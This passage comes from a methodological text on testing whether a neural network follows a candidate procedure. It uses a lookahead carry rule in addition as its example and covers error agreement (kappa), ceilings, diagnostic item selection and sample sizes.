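This baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for shared difficulty, because e₁ and e₂ are averages over all questions. In the example with easy and hard halves, both error rates are 0.2, so the formula gives an 11% probability that both systems are wrong when at least one is. The true probability is 22%, because the errors cluster in the hard half. If wrong answers match half the time, the two unconnected systems get a corrected score of 0.06 when it should be zero. Replacing the averages with an estimated error rate for each question would fix this.

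### When the procedure makes the items hard

All these corrections assume that difficulty is separate from procedure. Suppose the reference networks used to measure difficulty all run the lookahead rule. Among 1,000 random sums, they fail half of the time on the 100 or so whose tens digits add to 9, and never on the rest. Sorting the sums by difficulty will separate exactly these two groups. Within the hard group, two systems running the rule guess independently, so their kappa is zero. Neither makes any errors in the easy group, so the correction has removed all the evidence for the right candidate.

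Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in software, an input's difficulty is an average over the programs that developers might write, so it depends on how they write them. In their worked example, only the fourth of four possible programs fails on a particular input. That input's difficulty is 0.3, the probability that developers write the fourth program. If they always wrote that program, the input's difficulty would be 1 and every other input's would be 0.

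*KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by the share of examinees who got it wrong, using the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam. Measures based on the models' own outputs predicted the models' accuracy better, but the paper rejects them as a definition of difficulty because they are calculated from the outputs they are supposed to predict. Human error rates can also mislead. If pupils often forgot to carry, sums with carries would look hard, and correcting for that difficulty could hide a network's use of the no-carry rule.

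The best measures of difficulty come from systems that the investigator has good reason to think do not use the candidate procedure, or from features that the candidate does not use. If neither is available, it makes sense to report kappa both with and without the correction, because the uncorrected score may include agreement that comes from difficulty, while the corrected score may exclude agreement that comes from the procedure.

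### The ceiling for a procedure that guesses

A perfect copy of the network's procedure would not necessarily score 1. On 1,000 random additions, the lookahead rule has to guess on about 100. Two independent runs each get about 50 of these wrong and share 25 errors. Chance alone would give 2.5 shared errors, so

κ = (25 − 2.5) / (50 − 2.5) = 0.47.

If the network runs the lookahead rule and makes its guesses independently, the rule can be expected to score at most 0.47. That score is labeled "moderate" agreement, even though the rule would be exactly right.

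The ceiling depends on the share of items, g, on which the rule has to guess. Two runs of the rule have an expected kappa of (1 − g) / (2 − g), which is close to 0.5 when guesses are rare and 0 when every item requires one. In the table of ten sums, g is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.29. Adding more sums that require a guess therefore lowers the ceiling, even though these seem the most relevant to the rule.

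Slips lower it too. Suppose each run also gives a wrong answer at random on a small share of all sums:

| Slip rate | Expected kappa between two runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.23 |

Even a slip rate of 1% lowers the ceiling noticeably, because it applies to the 90% of sums on which the rule never fails. At a slip rate of 5%, the ceiling is barely above the 0.20 that difficulty alone produced in the example with two halves.

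The ceiling for same-answer agreement is 100%. Without slips, the lookahead rule can give only one wrong answer to each sum, so two runs that both get a sum wrong will give the same answer. A correct candidate should therefore have a match rate of 100% but a kappa of only 0.47, a combination that would be hard to explain by difficulty alone.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

For a candidate, the investigator can calculate the ceiling from its stored probabilities or simulate two runs. For a network, whose error probabilities are unknown, the investigator has to ask each item several times. If the network fails kᵢ times in K runs on item i, the probability that two separate runs both fail is best estimated by

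kᵢ(kᵢ − 1) / [K(K − 1)].

Averaging this over all items gives the expected share of joint errors, s. If ē is the overall error rate, the network's agreement with itself is (s − ē²) / (ē − ē²).

Squaring the observed error rate gives too high a value because it also pairs each run with itself. For a sum that the network misses in two of five runs, squaring 2/5 gives 0.16, whereas counting only pairs of different runs gives 2 × 1 / (5 × 4) = 0.10. With five runs of the lookahead rule, squaring would raise the estimated ceiling from 0.47 to 0.58.

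Repeated runs need to use the same prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. After allowing for the average error on each item in each run, the remaining errors in repeated answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). After allowing only for the average error on each item across runs, the correlation reached 0.65 in one model. Some runs had used different versions of the prompt, so answers from the same run shared the effect of its prompt and were not independent samples.

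A candidate algorithm can agree with a network more closely than the network agrees with itself. The network that runs a faulty rule and randomly departs from it on 5% of items has a kappa of 0.81 with a second run of itself. The rule alone, with no departures, would have a kappa of 0.90 with the same network, because only one of the two records would then contain random departures. Self-agreement is the right ceiling for a candidate that has the network's own error probabilities, but a candidate that predicts the more likely result on each item can exceed it.

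When a network gives nearly the same answer every time, as language models do at the settings Baeumel and colleagues used, its agreement with itself is close to 1. But the lookahead rule can't be expected to score more than 0.47, because it doesn't predict which way the network will guess. The gap between the two numbers measures how much of the network's behaviour the rule leaves unexplained. A candidate that included whatever determines those guesses could score above 0.47.

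If the question is about a type of network rather than one trained copy, the ceiling is the score between separate training runs of the same network. Meding and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with only the randomness of the graphics hardware left to vary, and kappa was only around 0.7. A different architecture scored about the same. Against a ceiling of 0.7, that score gives no sign that the two designs differ on those images, though against a perfect 1 it would suggest that they differ somewhat.

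## Choosing items on which the candidates disagree

A network's answer to an item can favor one candidate over another only if the two candidates predict different answers or different chances of error. Such an item is *diagnostic* for that pair, but most randomly sampled items are not diagnostic.

Full addition and the lookahead rule differ only when the tens digits add up to 9, so about 900 of 1,000 random sums are useless for telling them apart. The no-carry rule is much easier to distinguish from full addition, because the two differ on about 700 of the 1,000.

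*Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) describes an example from psychology, the priority heuristic, which is a rule that people might use to choose between gambles. Its inventors compared it with established models when they introduced it in 2006, but on 89% of the problems it predicted the same choice as one of those models. When other researchers added problems on which the two differed, the heuristic did far worse.

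The numbers in an item matter too. Xu and Yu give the example of a pupil who answers −4 to (−2)². The pupil may have computed −(2²) or (−2) × 2. Changing the problem to (−3)² separates these mistakes, since they now give −9 and −6. Changing it to (−2)³ would not detect the first mistake, because −(2³) equals the correct answer, −8.

### Siegler's balance problems

In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler designed a set of problems to find out which rule a child uses to predict how a balance scale will move. The child sees blocks on each side of a beam, at various distances from the middle, and says whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks by their distance on each side and compare the products.

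Hofman, Visser and colleagues described Siegler's four rules and a later addition to them in 2015:

- **Rule I** compares only the numbers of blocks.
- **Rule II** does the same, but compares the distances if the numbers are equal.
- **Rule III** considers both, and guesses if they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV** compares the products.
- **The addition rule** adds blocks and distance on each side and compares the totals.

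Siegler used six types of problem. In three, blocks and distance do not conflict. In the other three, one side has more blocks and the other has the greater distance. The table gives an example of each, plus one extra problem. "4 at 2" means four blocks at distance 2.

| Type | Left | Right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | level | level | level | level | level |
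| Weight | 3 at 2 | 2 at 2 | left | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 3 at 3 | 3 at 2 | **level** | left | left | left | left |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | left | left | guesses | left | left |
| Conflict-distance | 2 at 4 | 3 at 2 | **right** | **right** | guesses | left | left |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2 | 2 at 3 | **left** | **left** | guesses | level | level |
| Extra conflict-weight | 3 at 2 | 1 at 5 | left | left | guesses | **right** | left |

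*Wrong answers are in bold.*

Each of Siegler's four rules produces its own pattern of answers. Rules I and II always give the right answer to conflict-weight problems, while a child using Rule III has to guess. Accuracy can mislead, because a child who moves from Rule II to the more sophisticated Rule III gets worse at these problems.

The first six problems cannot separate the addition rule from Rule IV, because in each of them comparing sums gives the same prediction as comparing products. The extra problem separates them because its products are 6 and 5, so the beam tips left, while its sums are 5 and 6, so the addition rule predicts that it tips right. A set of items that separates the original candidates may not separate a new one from them, so the investigator has to recheck the items whenever a candidate is added.

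Rule-based theories also predict that all problems of one type are equally hard. A rival theory holds that children weigh blocks against distance, so they do better when the two sides differ more. Hofman and colleagues report that earlier researchers found this effect, but that re-analyses confirmed it only for very large differences. An investigator can test for it by varying the size of the difference within each problem type.

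### Scoring items with a program

A table like Siegler's is manageable for a few candidates. For larger sets of candidates, Jekel and colleagues proposed *Euclidian Diagnostic Task Selection*, which scores every possible item by how far apart the candidates' predictions are.

They developed it for problems in which people choose between two options, A and B, using four yes/no cues. A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the right option. In one of their examples, the validities are 80%, 70%, 60% and 55%. "Take-the-best" follows the most valid cue that distinguishes the options. "Equal weight" counts the cues in favor of each option. "Weighted additive" weights each cue by how far its validity exceeds 50%.

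In 2003 Bröder and Schiffer had proposed a method for inferring such strategies from people's choices. It depends on problems that separate the strategies, and three types are enough for these three:

| Cues for A | Cues for B | Take-the-best | Equal weight | Weighted additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 80% | B | A | A |
| 70%, 55% | 80% | B | A | B |
| 55% | none | A | A | A |

The last type of item doesn't distinguish between the listed strategies, but it is still worth including because someone who often chooses B on these items is either guessing or using some other strategy.

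With four cues there are 40 different problems, once mirror images and duplicates are gone. The selection method has five steps:

1. Work out what each strategy predicts for each problem.
2. Calculate the distance between the predictions of every pair of strategies. With choices alone, this is the difference in the probability of choosing A: 1 if the strategies make opposite choices, ½ if one of them guesses, and 0 if they agree.
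3. Rescale the distances so that each pair's largest distance over all problems is 1 and its smallest is 0.
4. Average the distances over all pairs and select the problems with the highest averages.
5. Check that every pair has at least one selected problem with a high distance (Jekel and colleagues used 0.75), and swap problems if necessary.

If the strategies also predict other measures, such as decision time and confidence, the distance between two strategies becomes

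distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²],

where the x's are one strategy's predictions for the three measures and the y's are the other's, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method also applies to addition, with one change. Because an answer can be any number, the distance between two candidates is the share of probability that they do not place on the same answers. The next table gives scores for five sums, using the ten pairs formed by full addition, the three versions of the lookahead rule and the no-carry rule.

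| Sum | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 0 |
| 236 + 125 | 0.40 |
| 246 + 155 | 0.90 |
| 252 + 163 | 0.40 |
| 256 + 142 | 0.65 |

The item 246 + 155 scores highest, but it does not separate one pair of candidates, because full addition and the version that always carries both answer 401. The fifth step of the method detects this. Adding the item 256 + 142, which the two answer with 398 and 498, separates every pair.

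Jekel and colleagues tested the method by simulating more than half a million people, each of whom used one of five strategies with some random errors. Each simulated person answered six problems ten times. The researchers then counted how often they could identify each person's strategy.

| Measures used | Most diagnostic problems | Random problems | Least diagnostic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
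| Choices | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Choices and times | 93.4% | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| Choices, times and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 80.7% |

Guessing at random among the five strategies would be right 20% of the time. With choices alone, the least diagnostic problems led to the right strategy less often than that, because ties counted as failures. Diagnostic problems matter most when choices are the only evidence, as when an investigator has only a network's answers.

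These percentages are also optimistic because the strategy that produced the data was always one of the candidates, so the simulation does not show what happens when all the candidates are wrong.

### The five carry sets

The five sums scored above come from the sets that Baeumel and colleagues built to test the lookahead rule. They needed these sets because their overall result was weak evidence. They predicted 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, but the figure should have been 95%, because some totals of two digits are more likely than others.

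The same correction applies when the model adds more than two numbers. With k numbers (up to ten), the carry can be as high as k − 1, and the rule is ambiguous for k − 1 of the ten possible last digits of the column sum. These last digits are equally likely, so the rule guesses on 20% of sums with three numbers and 30% with four. Its accuracy should be 90% and 85%, not the 92.8% and 87.8% that Baeumel and colleagues calculated.

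Each of the four observed accuracies for adding two numbers is based on 5,000 sums, so chance could shift it by about half a percentage point. The mistaken prediction fits two of them, Gemma's 97.12% and Mistral's 97.46%, while the corrected prediction fits only Mistral's 94.60%.

Even a perfect fit would have been weak evidence, because full addition with random slips on 3% of sums would also score 97%. But it would score about 97% on each of the five sets, whereas the lookahead rule should fail on only two. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right on the 100 sums in each set. It also gives predictions for the noisy version of full addition, in which random noise shifts the estimated carry.

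| Example | Lookahead rule | Noisy full addition | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 50% | 69% | 77% | 81% |
| 252 + 163 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| 256 + 142 | 50% | 76% | 71% | 86% |

*The noisy predictions use a standard deviation of 0.05 and assume evenly spread digits, with no carry from the units in sums like 252 + 163.*

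These results rule out full addition with a constant slip rate, which overall accuracy alone could not have done. Mistral made 52 errors on the first digit, all in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9. Gemma made 35, and 33 of them were in those two sets.

They also count against the lookahead rule as written. A model that guessed at random on these sums would get between 40 and 60 right in nearly every set of 100. Mistral got 77 and 71 right, and Gemma got 81 and 86. The versions that always or never carry fail even more clearly, since each would score 0% in one of the two sets. Baeumel and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that the rule "forms an upper bound for LLM performance", but both models scored higher than the rule in the sets designed to test it.

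Noisy full addition comes closer, although nobody fitted its noise level to these models. The five sets were not designed to separate it from the lookahead rule. Other sums can do so:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Units digits add up to | Lookahead rule | Noisy full addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 + 141 | 9 | 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 254 + 144 | 9 | 8 | 50% | 34% |
| 260 + 141 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
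| 264 + 144 | 10 | 8 | 0% | 5% |

*The last two columns give the chance of a wrong first digit.*

The balance-scale question arises here too. The lookahead rule treats all sums whose tens digits add up to 9 alike, while the noisy model makes errors more likely the closer a sum is to the point where a carry begins. Sorting the 200 existing answers from the two hard sets by units digits would be a useful test.

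### Tests on newer models

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were small models when they were released, and by late 2026 they are also old. Bie and colleagues tested much stronger models, though newer ones have since surpassed them. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were at close carries, where a column totals 9 or 10 including any incoming carry.

This does not confirm the lookahead rule, because close carries include columns where the rule never fails. In a long sum, about 19% of columns are close carries. The rule has to guess only when a column's digits add up to 9, which happens in 10% of all columns. In the other close carries, the digits add up to 8 with an incoming carry or to 10 without one. If a network runs the lookahead rule, all of its close-carry errors should follow columns whose digits add up to 9. If every close carry is equally likely to lead to an error, only about 53% should. Bie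 and colleagues sorted errors by the total including the carry, which mixes the two groups.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small but more recent model, 10,000 addition problems with three ten-digit numbers each. The model's error rate peaked where the columns to the right came close to producing one more carry, and their noise model explained 80% of the variation in error rates. The lookahead rule would also produce many of its errors near those points, so the peaks alone do not distinguish it from the noise model. Sums like 250 + 141 and 260 + 141 would be more informative.

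### Building a set

The investigator first lists the features of an item that affect at least one candidate's prediction, then chooses items that cover every combination of those features. For the lookahead rule and the no-carry rule, two features matter: whether the tens digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9, and whether the units produce a carry. The published examples of Baeumel and colleagues cover five of the six combinations. They leave out sums such as 256 + 167, in which the tens digits add up to more than 9 and the units produce a carry. To test the noisy model as well, the investigator would vary the exact sum of the units digits.

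Leaving out a combination can hide errors. About 20% of random sums have carries in both columns. If each of the five sets is weighted by how common such sums are, and all sums whose tens digits add up to more than 9 are counted in the 252 + 163 set, Gemma should get 97.7% of random sums right without a solved example, close to its actual 97.12%. The same calculation gives 97.4% for Mistral, but it scored only 94.60%, so roughly half of its errors on random sums must come from something the five sets did not capture. If sums with two carries were responsible, Mistral would have to fail on about 14% of them, which would be easy to check.

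Length has to stay constant across the combinations, because longer sums are harder for many reasons. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower on four-digit and six-digit ones. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) separated length from carrying by writing numbers in different bases, such as 6, 8 and 16. All three comparisons planned before training pointed to carries as the source of difficulty. Numbers whose length is a multiple of three are also a sensible choice for models that read digits in groups of three, as GPT-5 does.

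**Familiarity** is harder to control. A network may have seen some sums many times in training, so items that look hard can turn out to be easy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that some problems built to have long chains of carries were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. Drawing the digits at random within each combination avoids conspicuous patterns such as 999 + 1. Changing as little as possible between items also helps. The sums 236 + 155, 246 + 155 and 256 + 155 differ in a single digit, but the lookahead rule has to guess only on 246 + 155.

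The test should include some items that every candidate gets right. If the network often fails on 231 + 124, its errors have a source that none of the candidates includes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also uses, as a control, problems whose digits suggest a long chain of carries but do not produce one. A network that reacts to the appearance of the digits would fail on these as well as on problems with real carry chains.

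The network also has to make some errors, but not too many. Llama-3 got at least 99% of the sums right in all five sets, because it writes a three-digit answer in one piece and doesn't have to write the first digit before the others. So Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, where a carry had to pass from the second half of the answer to the first. Its accuracy then fell sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts two columns to the right of the first half.

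Testing current models requires still longer numbers, but on two random 30-digit numbers the lookahead rule has to guess about three times and gets the whole sum right less than a quarter of the time. The investigator can prevent this by choosing digits so that exactly one column adds up to 9. The rule then gets the sum right half of the time, and the position of any error is easier to interpret.

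At the other extreme, if a network fails on every item, we learn nothing from its correct/incorrect record, but we may still learn from its wrong answers. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes tiny networks that got 0%, 0% and 0.72% of three-digit sums right in three sets with different carries. The wrong digits they gave most often showed that they were using the hundreds place only to mark whether a carry had arrived.

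Finally, after the investigator has settled the candidates and the design, the program that generates the items should produce a new set for the actual test, with the same number of items per combination. It also helps to include a random sample. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses 10,000 random additions of 32-digit numbers, along with 500 additions for each minimum length of carry chain. The random additions measure the network's general performance and can reveal errors that the designed sets miss, as they did with Mistral.

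Psychologists worry that an unusual set of problems may change the strategy people use. This is less of a concern for a network that receives each sum in a separate prompt, because it cannot adapt to the rest of the set. A solved example in the prompt can still affect how the network solves the sum, so any such example should be the same for every item.

### Kappa depends on the set

Using a set with many diagnostic items changes every summary score. Gemma got the first digit right in 97% of random sums but 93% of those in the five sets combined, because the sets contain more hard sums. Kappa also changes, though not always in the same direction.

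| Items | "Never carries" and no-carry rule | Gemma and guessing lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sums | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Five sets of equal size | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Only sums like 246 + 155 and 256 + 142 | 1 | 0 |

*Kappa for Gemma uses its error rate on the first digit in each set and assumes that its errors are independent of the rule's guesses.*

The systems are the same in every row. The two rules in the middle column look almost unrelated on random sums because the no-carry rule makes many more errors. They look identical on the last set because both get every sum like 246 + 155 wrong and every sum like 256 + 142 right. For Gemma and the lookahead rule, kappa drops to 0 on that set because the rule guesses on every sum.

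A kappa of 0.29 from one study and 0.20 from another therefore cannot show which pair of systems is more alike, unless both studies used the same items or at least the same mix of item types. Researchers should test all candidates on the same items and report the error counts for each type. Readers can then recalculate kappa for any mix, including the one found in random sums, as long as the test set includes every type that occurs in such sums.

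## How many items are needed

The number of items depends on what the investigator wants to find out. A few dozen can be enough to show that a kappa of 0.5 is above zero, but measuring that kappa to within 0.05 takes more than a thousand. Choosing between two candidates may take only a dozen items if the candidates predict different answers to all of them.

### How precisely kappa is known

In the example of 1,000 sums, the network and the candidate had a kappa of 0.56. Another 1,000 sums of the same kind would give a slightly different kappa. The *standard error* (SE) measures how much kappa typically varies from one such set to another. Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a *95% confidence interval*, which contains the true value for about 95% of sets.

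*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a test of software that classifies dental scans, uses a common approximation to plan its sample size:

SE ≈ √[A(1 − A) / n] / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement, C the chance agreement and n the number of items. If both systems are right on half the items, C is ½ and A is (1 + κ) / 2, so

SE = √[(1 − κ²) / n].

At a kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.17 wide with 400 items and 0.11 wide with 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

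An interval's width is twice its margin on each side, and the two are easy to confuse. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that 784 items are needed for an expected kappa of 0.70 and a precision of 0.05. It describes the 0.05 as the width of the interval, but 784 items give a margin of 0.05 on each side. An interval 0.05 wide would take about 3,135 items.

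Comparing more accurate systems takes more items because they make fewer errors. The next table assumes a true kappa of 0.5 and two equally accurate systems. Its widths come from a fuller formula that also allows for chance variation in the two accuracies.

| Accuracy | Width with 400 items | Width with 1,000 items | Items for a width of 0.2 | Errors per system in those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
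| 50% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 288 | 144 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 384 | 96 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 800 | 80 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 1,516 | 76 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 7,276 | 73 |

*The widths in the last row are rough, since a system at 99% makes only four errors in 400 items.*

For systems that are at least 75% accurate, the number of errors is a better guide than the number of items. Each system has to make roughly 70 to 100 errors for an interval 0.2 wide, regardless of how many items it gets right.

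The lookahead rule makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 random sums. A perfect copy of the rule that guesses independently has an expected kappa of 0.47, but about 95% of tests of this size would give a kappa between 0.35 and 0.60, so a single kappa of 0.38 would be no reason to reject the rule.

### The bootstrap over items

Klein and colleagues recommend finding the confidence interval by *bootstrapping*, which uses the items already collected to imitate drawing new sets. The program draws N items at random from the original N, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps both systems' results. The program computes kappa for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the kappa values. The same method works for the match rate and CAPA.

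Bootstrap estimates of kappa are biased downward when there are few items and the systems are nearly perfect or nearly always wrong. If a resampled set contains none of one system's errors, kappa is zero however well the original errors matched. With three errors in the original set, this happens in about 5% of resamples, and with one error, in about 37%. If both systems' errors are missing, kappa is undefined, and the program needs a rule for such cases. A Python package by Klein and colleagues includes a correction for bias in kappa.

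They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per system, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. At a kappa of 0.5, this gives an interval 0.12 to 0.18 wide. The figure of 1,000 is a compromise, because human volunteers have limited patience. A network can answer 10,000 sums with little compute, so an investigator who cannot make the items harder can often add more of them instead.

Many software packages calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, according to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. That is right for testing whether kappa is zero, but it usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. In the example of 1,000 sums, this method would give an interval from 0.49 to 0.62, whereas the correct interval runs from 0.47 to 0.64. According to the guide, the usual formulas also work poorly with two raters and fewer than 30 cases,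 or when agreement is above about 0.90.

### Testing a kappa against its baseline

If two equally accurate systems err independently and all items are equally hard, kappa averages about zero, with a standard error of 1/√n. With 160 items, 95% of kappa values would fall between −0.15 and 0.15, and with 1,280 items, between −0.055 and 0.055. Geirhos and colleagues used these numbers of images in their main experiments, so a kappa of 0.1 could be due to chance in the smaller experiments but not in the larger ones. They simulated the chance range because statisticians had found that the interval in Cohen's original article, which influential papers still used, was wrong.

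Klein and colleagues turn this into a significance test. Their program draws a plausible accuracy for each system, given its number of right and wrong answers, and simulates two independent systems with those accuracies. It repeats this many times, and the *p-value* is the share of simulations in which kappa is at least as far from zero as the observed kappa. With 1,000 simulations, the test cannot distinguish p-values smaller than 0.001.

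This test is easy to pass, because shared difficulty alone can make kappa positive. The simulated systems should therefore fail more often on the items that are hard for everyone. Alternatively, the investigator can compare the observed kappa with the kappas from shuffled errors. In the example of 1,000 sums, those rarely exceeded 0.14, while the observed kappa was 0.56.

A small gap takes many more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about

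n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance contributed by a single item, or n × SE². With a 5% slip rate, the lookahead rule's expected kappa with a copy of itself was 0.23. V is then about 2.1, and telling 0.23 apart from a baseline of 0.20 would take roughly 18,000 random sums. It would be far better to lower the baseline or choose other items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same formula to compare the accuracy of two language models. In the paper's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions.

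### Comparing two candidates against one network

Suppose a second candidate also gets 100 of the 1,000 sums wrong but shares only 52 errors with the network. Its kappa is then 0.47, with a confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.56. The first candidate's interval is 0.47 to 0.64. The data may still separate the candidates even though these intervals overlap, because both candidates answered the same sums as the network, and an unusual set of sums tends to move both scores in the same direction.

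Suppose also that the two candidates have the same result, right or wrong, on 960 of the sums. On each of these, the network agrees with both or with neither, so the sum cannot favor one candidate over the other. On the other 40, exactly one candidate is right, so the network must agree with just one of them. It agrees with the first on 28 and with the second on 12. If the network were equally likely to agree with either, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.7% of the time. Adding another 10,000 sums on which the candidates have the same result would not change that figure.

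A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the difference between the two kappas. The program resamples the sums, keeping the network's and both candidates' results for each sum together, and calculates both kappas from each new set. The difference here is 0.09, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.16. Treating the two kappas as independent would give an interval from −0.04 to 0.21, which includes zero and would wrongly make the result look inconclusive.

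If the candidates differ in accuracy, the difference in kappa also reflects their different chance agreement. Resampling accounts for this too, because the program recalculates chance agreement for each resample. But kappa still makes no use of sums on which the candidates give different wrong answers. Using those sums requires comparing the answers themselves in the bootstrap.

Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, gives a test for several kappas at once, such as those between each member of a group and one expert. The same test can compare several candidates with one network, but it needs a reasonable number of items. In the simulations in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024), which compares two medical tests using weighted kappas, the confidence intervals could fail with only 25 to 50 cases. Adding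 half a case to each cell of the tables, a common remedy, did not fix the intervals for the difference.

### Evidence from a single diagnostic item

With a small set of diagnostic items, the investigator can calculate how strongly each answer favors one candidate instead of computing kappa. Suppose an item has two possible answers, the two candidates predict different ones, and the slip rate is 0.1. The first candidate's answer then has probability 0.9 under the first candidate and 0.1 under the second. If the network gives that answer, the *likelihood ratio* is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1 in favor of the first candidate. If it gives the other answer, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favor of the second.

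Ratios from independent items multiply, so it is convenient to add their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197. If the first candidate is correct, the average log-likelihood ratio per item is

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.76.

If the network slips once on a dozen such items, it matches the correct candidate 11 times and the other once, which gives a combined ratio of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. There is a 99.6% chance that a dozen items will favor the correct candidate by at least 6,561 to 1. These ratios hold only if the slips are independent and the slip rate is right. They also compare only the two candidates, both of which may be wrong.

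The next table compares different kinds of items, all with a slip rate of 0.1. The last column shows how many items of each kind are needed for the average evidence to reach 1,000 to 1.

| Items | Average log-likelihood ratio per item | Items for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates always predict opposite answers | 1.76 | 4 |
| One candidate always guesses | 0.37 | 19 |
| Random sums, opposite answers on one in ten | 0.18 | 40 |
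| Random sums, one candidate guesses on one in ten | 0.037 | 188 |

*Where one candidate guesses, the figures assume that the other is correct.*

Two variants of the lookahead rule, one that always carries and one that never does, predict different first digits whenever the tens digits add up to 9. A dozen of these sums distinguish the two variants about as well as 120 random sums. Full addition and the lookahead rule that guesses are harder to distinguish, because both are quite likely to give the correct answer. It would take about 570 random sums to favor full addition over the guessing rule as strongly as those dozen sums favor one variant over the other.

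Each item provides much less evidence as slips become more common. At a slip rate of 0.25, an item on which two algorithms make opposite predictions yields an average log likelihood ratio of only 0.55 (natural log), less than a third of the average at a slip rate of 0.1. Items with open answers can provide more evidence. If a slip rate of 0.1 is spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.005, and an answer that matches one algorithm's prediction favors that algorithm by 0.9 / 0.005, or 180 to 1. The investigator has to check that the slips are spread evenly.

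### When more answers do not mean more items

Asking a network the same sum ten times does not produce ten items. Miller separates two sources of variance in an average score. One is the choice of questions, and the other is randomness in the answers to each question. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + answer variance / K) / n.

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the answer variance. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice lowers the total variance by a third and asking four times lowers it by half, but more repeats can never lower it by more than two thirds. If the network always gives the same answer to a question, repeats don't reduce the variance at all. Counting ten identical answers to each of 100 sums as 1,000 items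 would make the confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Repeats can still be worthwhile when answers vary a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that variation in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an ordinary unpaired comparison of two typical models could detect a difference of 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. But Wang warns that the spread between repeated runs on the same questions doesn't show how much the score would change with different questions.

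Researchers sometimes lower a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove noise from its answers. Miller advises against this because it can increase the variance between questions. In one example with true/false questions, that variance triples.

Near-duplicate items also make a result look more precise than it is. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages, for 2,500 in total. Miller found that the standard error was 1.88 times as large when the calculation treated the versions of a question as a group, so MGSM gives only about as much precision as 700 independent questions. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05, which makes it equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions.

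The loss depends on the size of the groups and on how similar the results within them are. Vanbelle uses the *design effect*,

1 + r(m − 1),

where m is the number of items in a group and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. (Vanbelle applies the factor to the standard error, but by its usual definition it multiplies the variance.) For 1,000 sums made from 100 templates, ten from each, with r at 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so they are worth about 270 independent sums. In Vanbelle's simulations, tests that ignored the groups often found differences between kappas that were really equal, especially when r was above 0.3.

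The remedy is a *clustered bootstrap*, which draws whole groups with replacement and keeps all the items in each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by grouping paraphrases of the same question. An investigator testing addition would put 236 + 155, 246 + 155 and 256 + 155 in one group, since they share five of their six digits. All repeated answers to the same sum also belong in one group, even if they come from separate runs.

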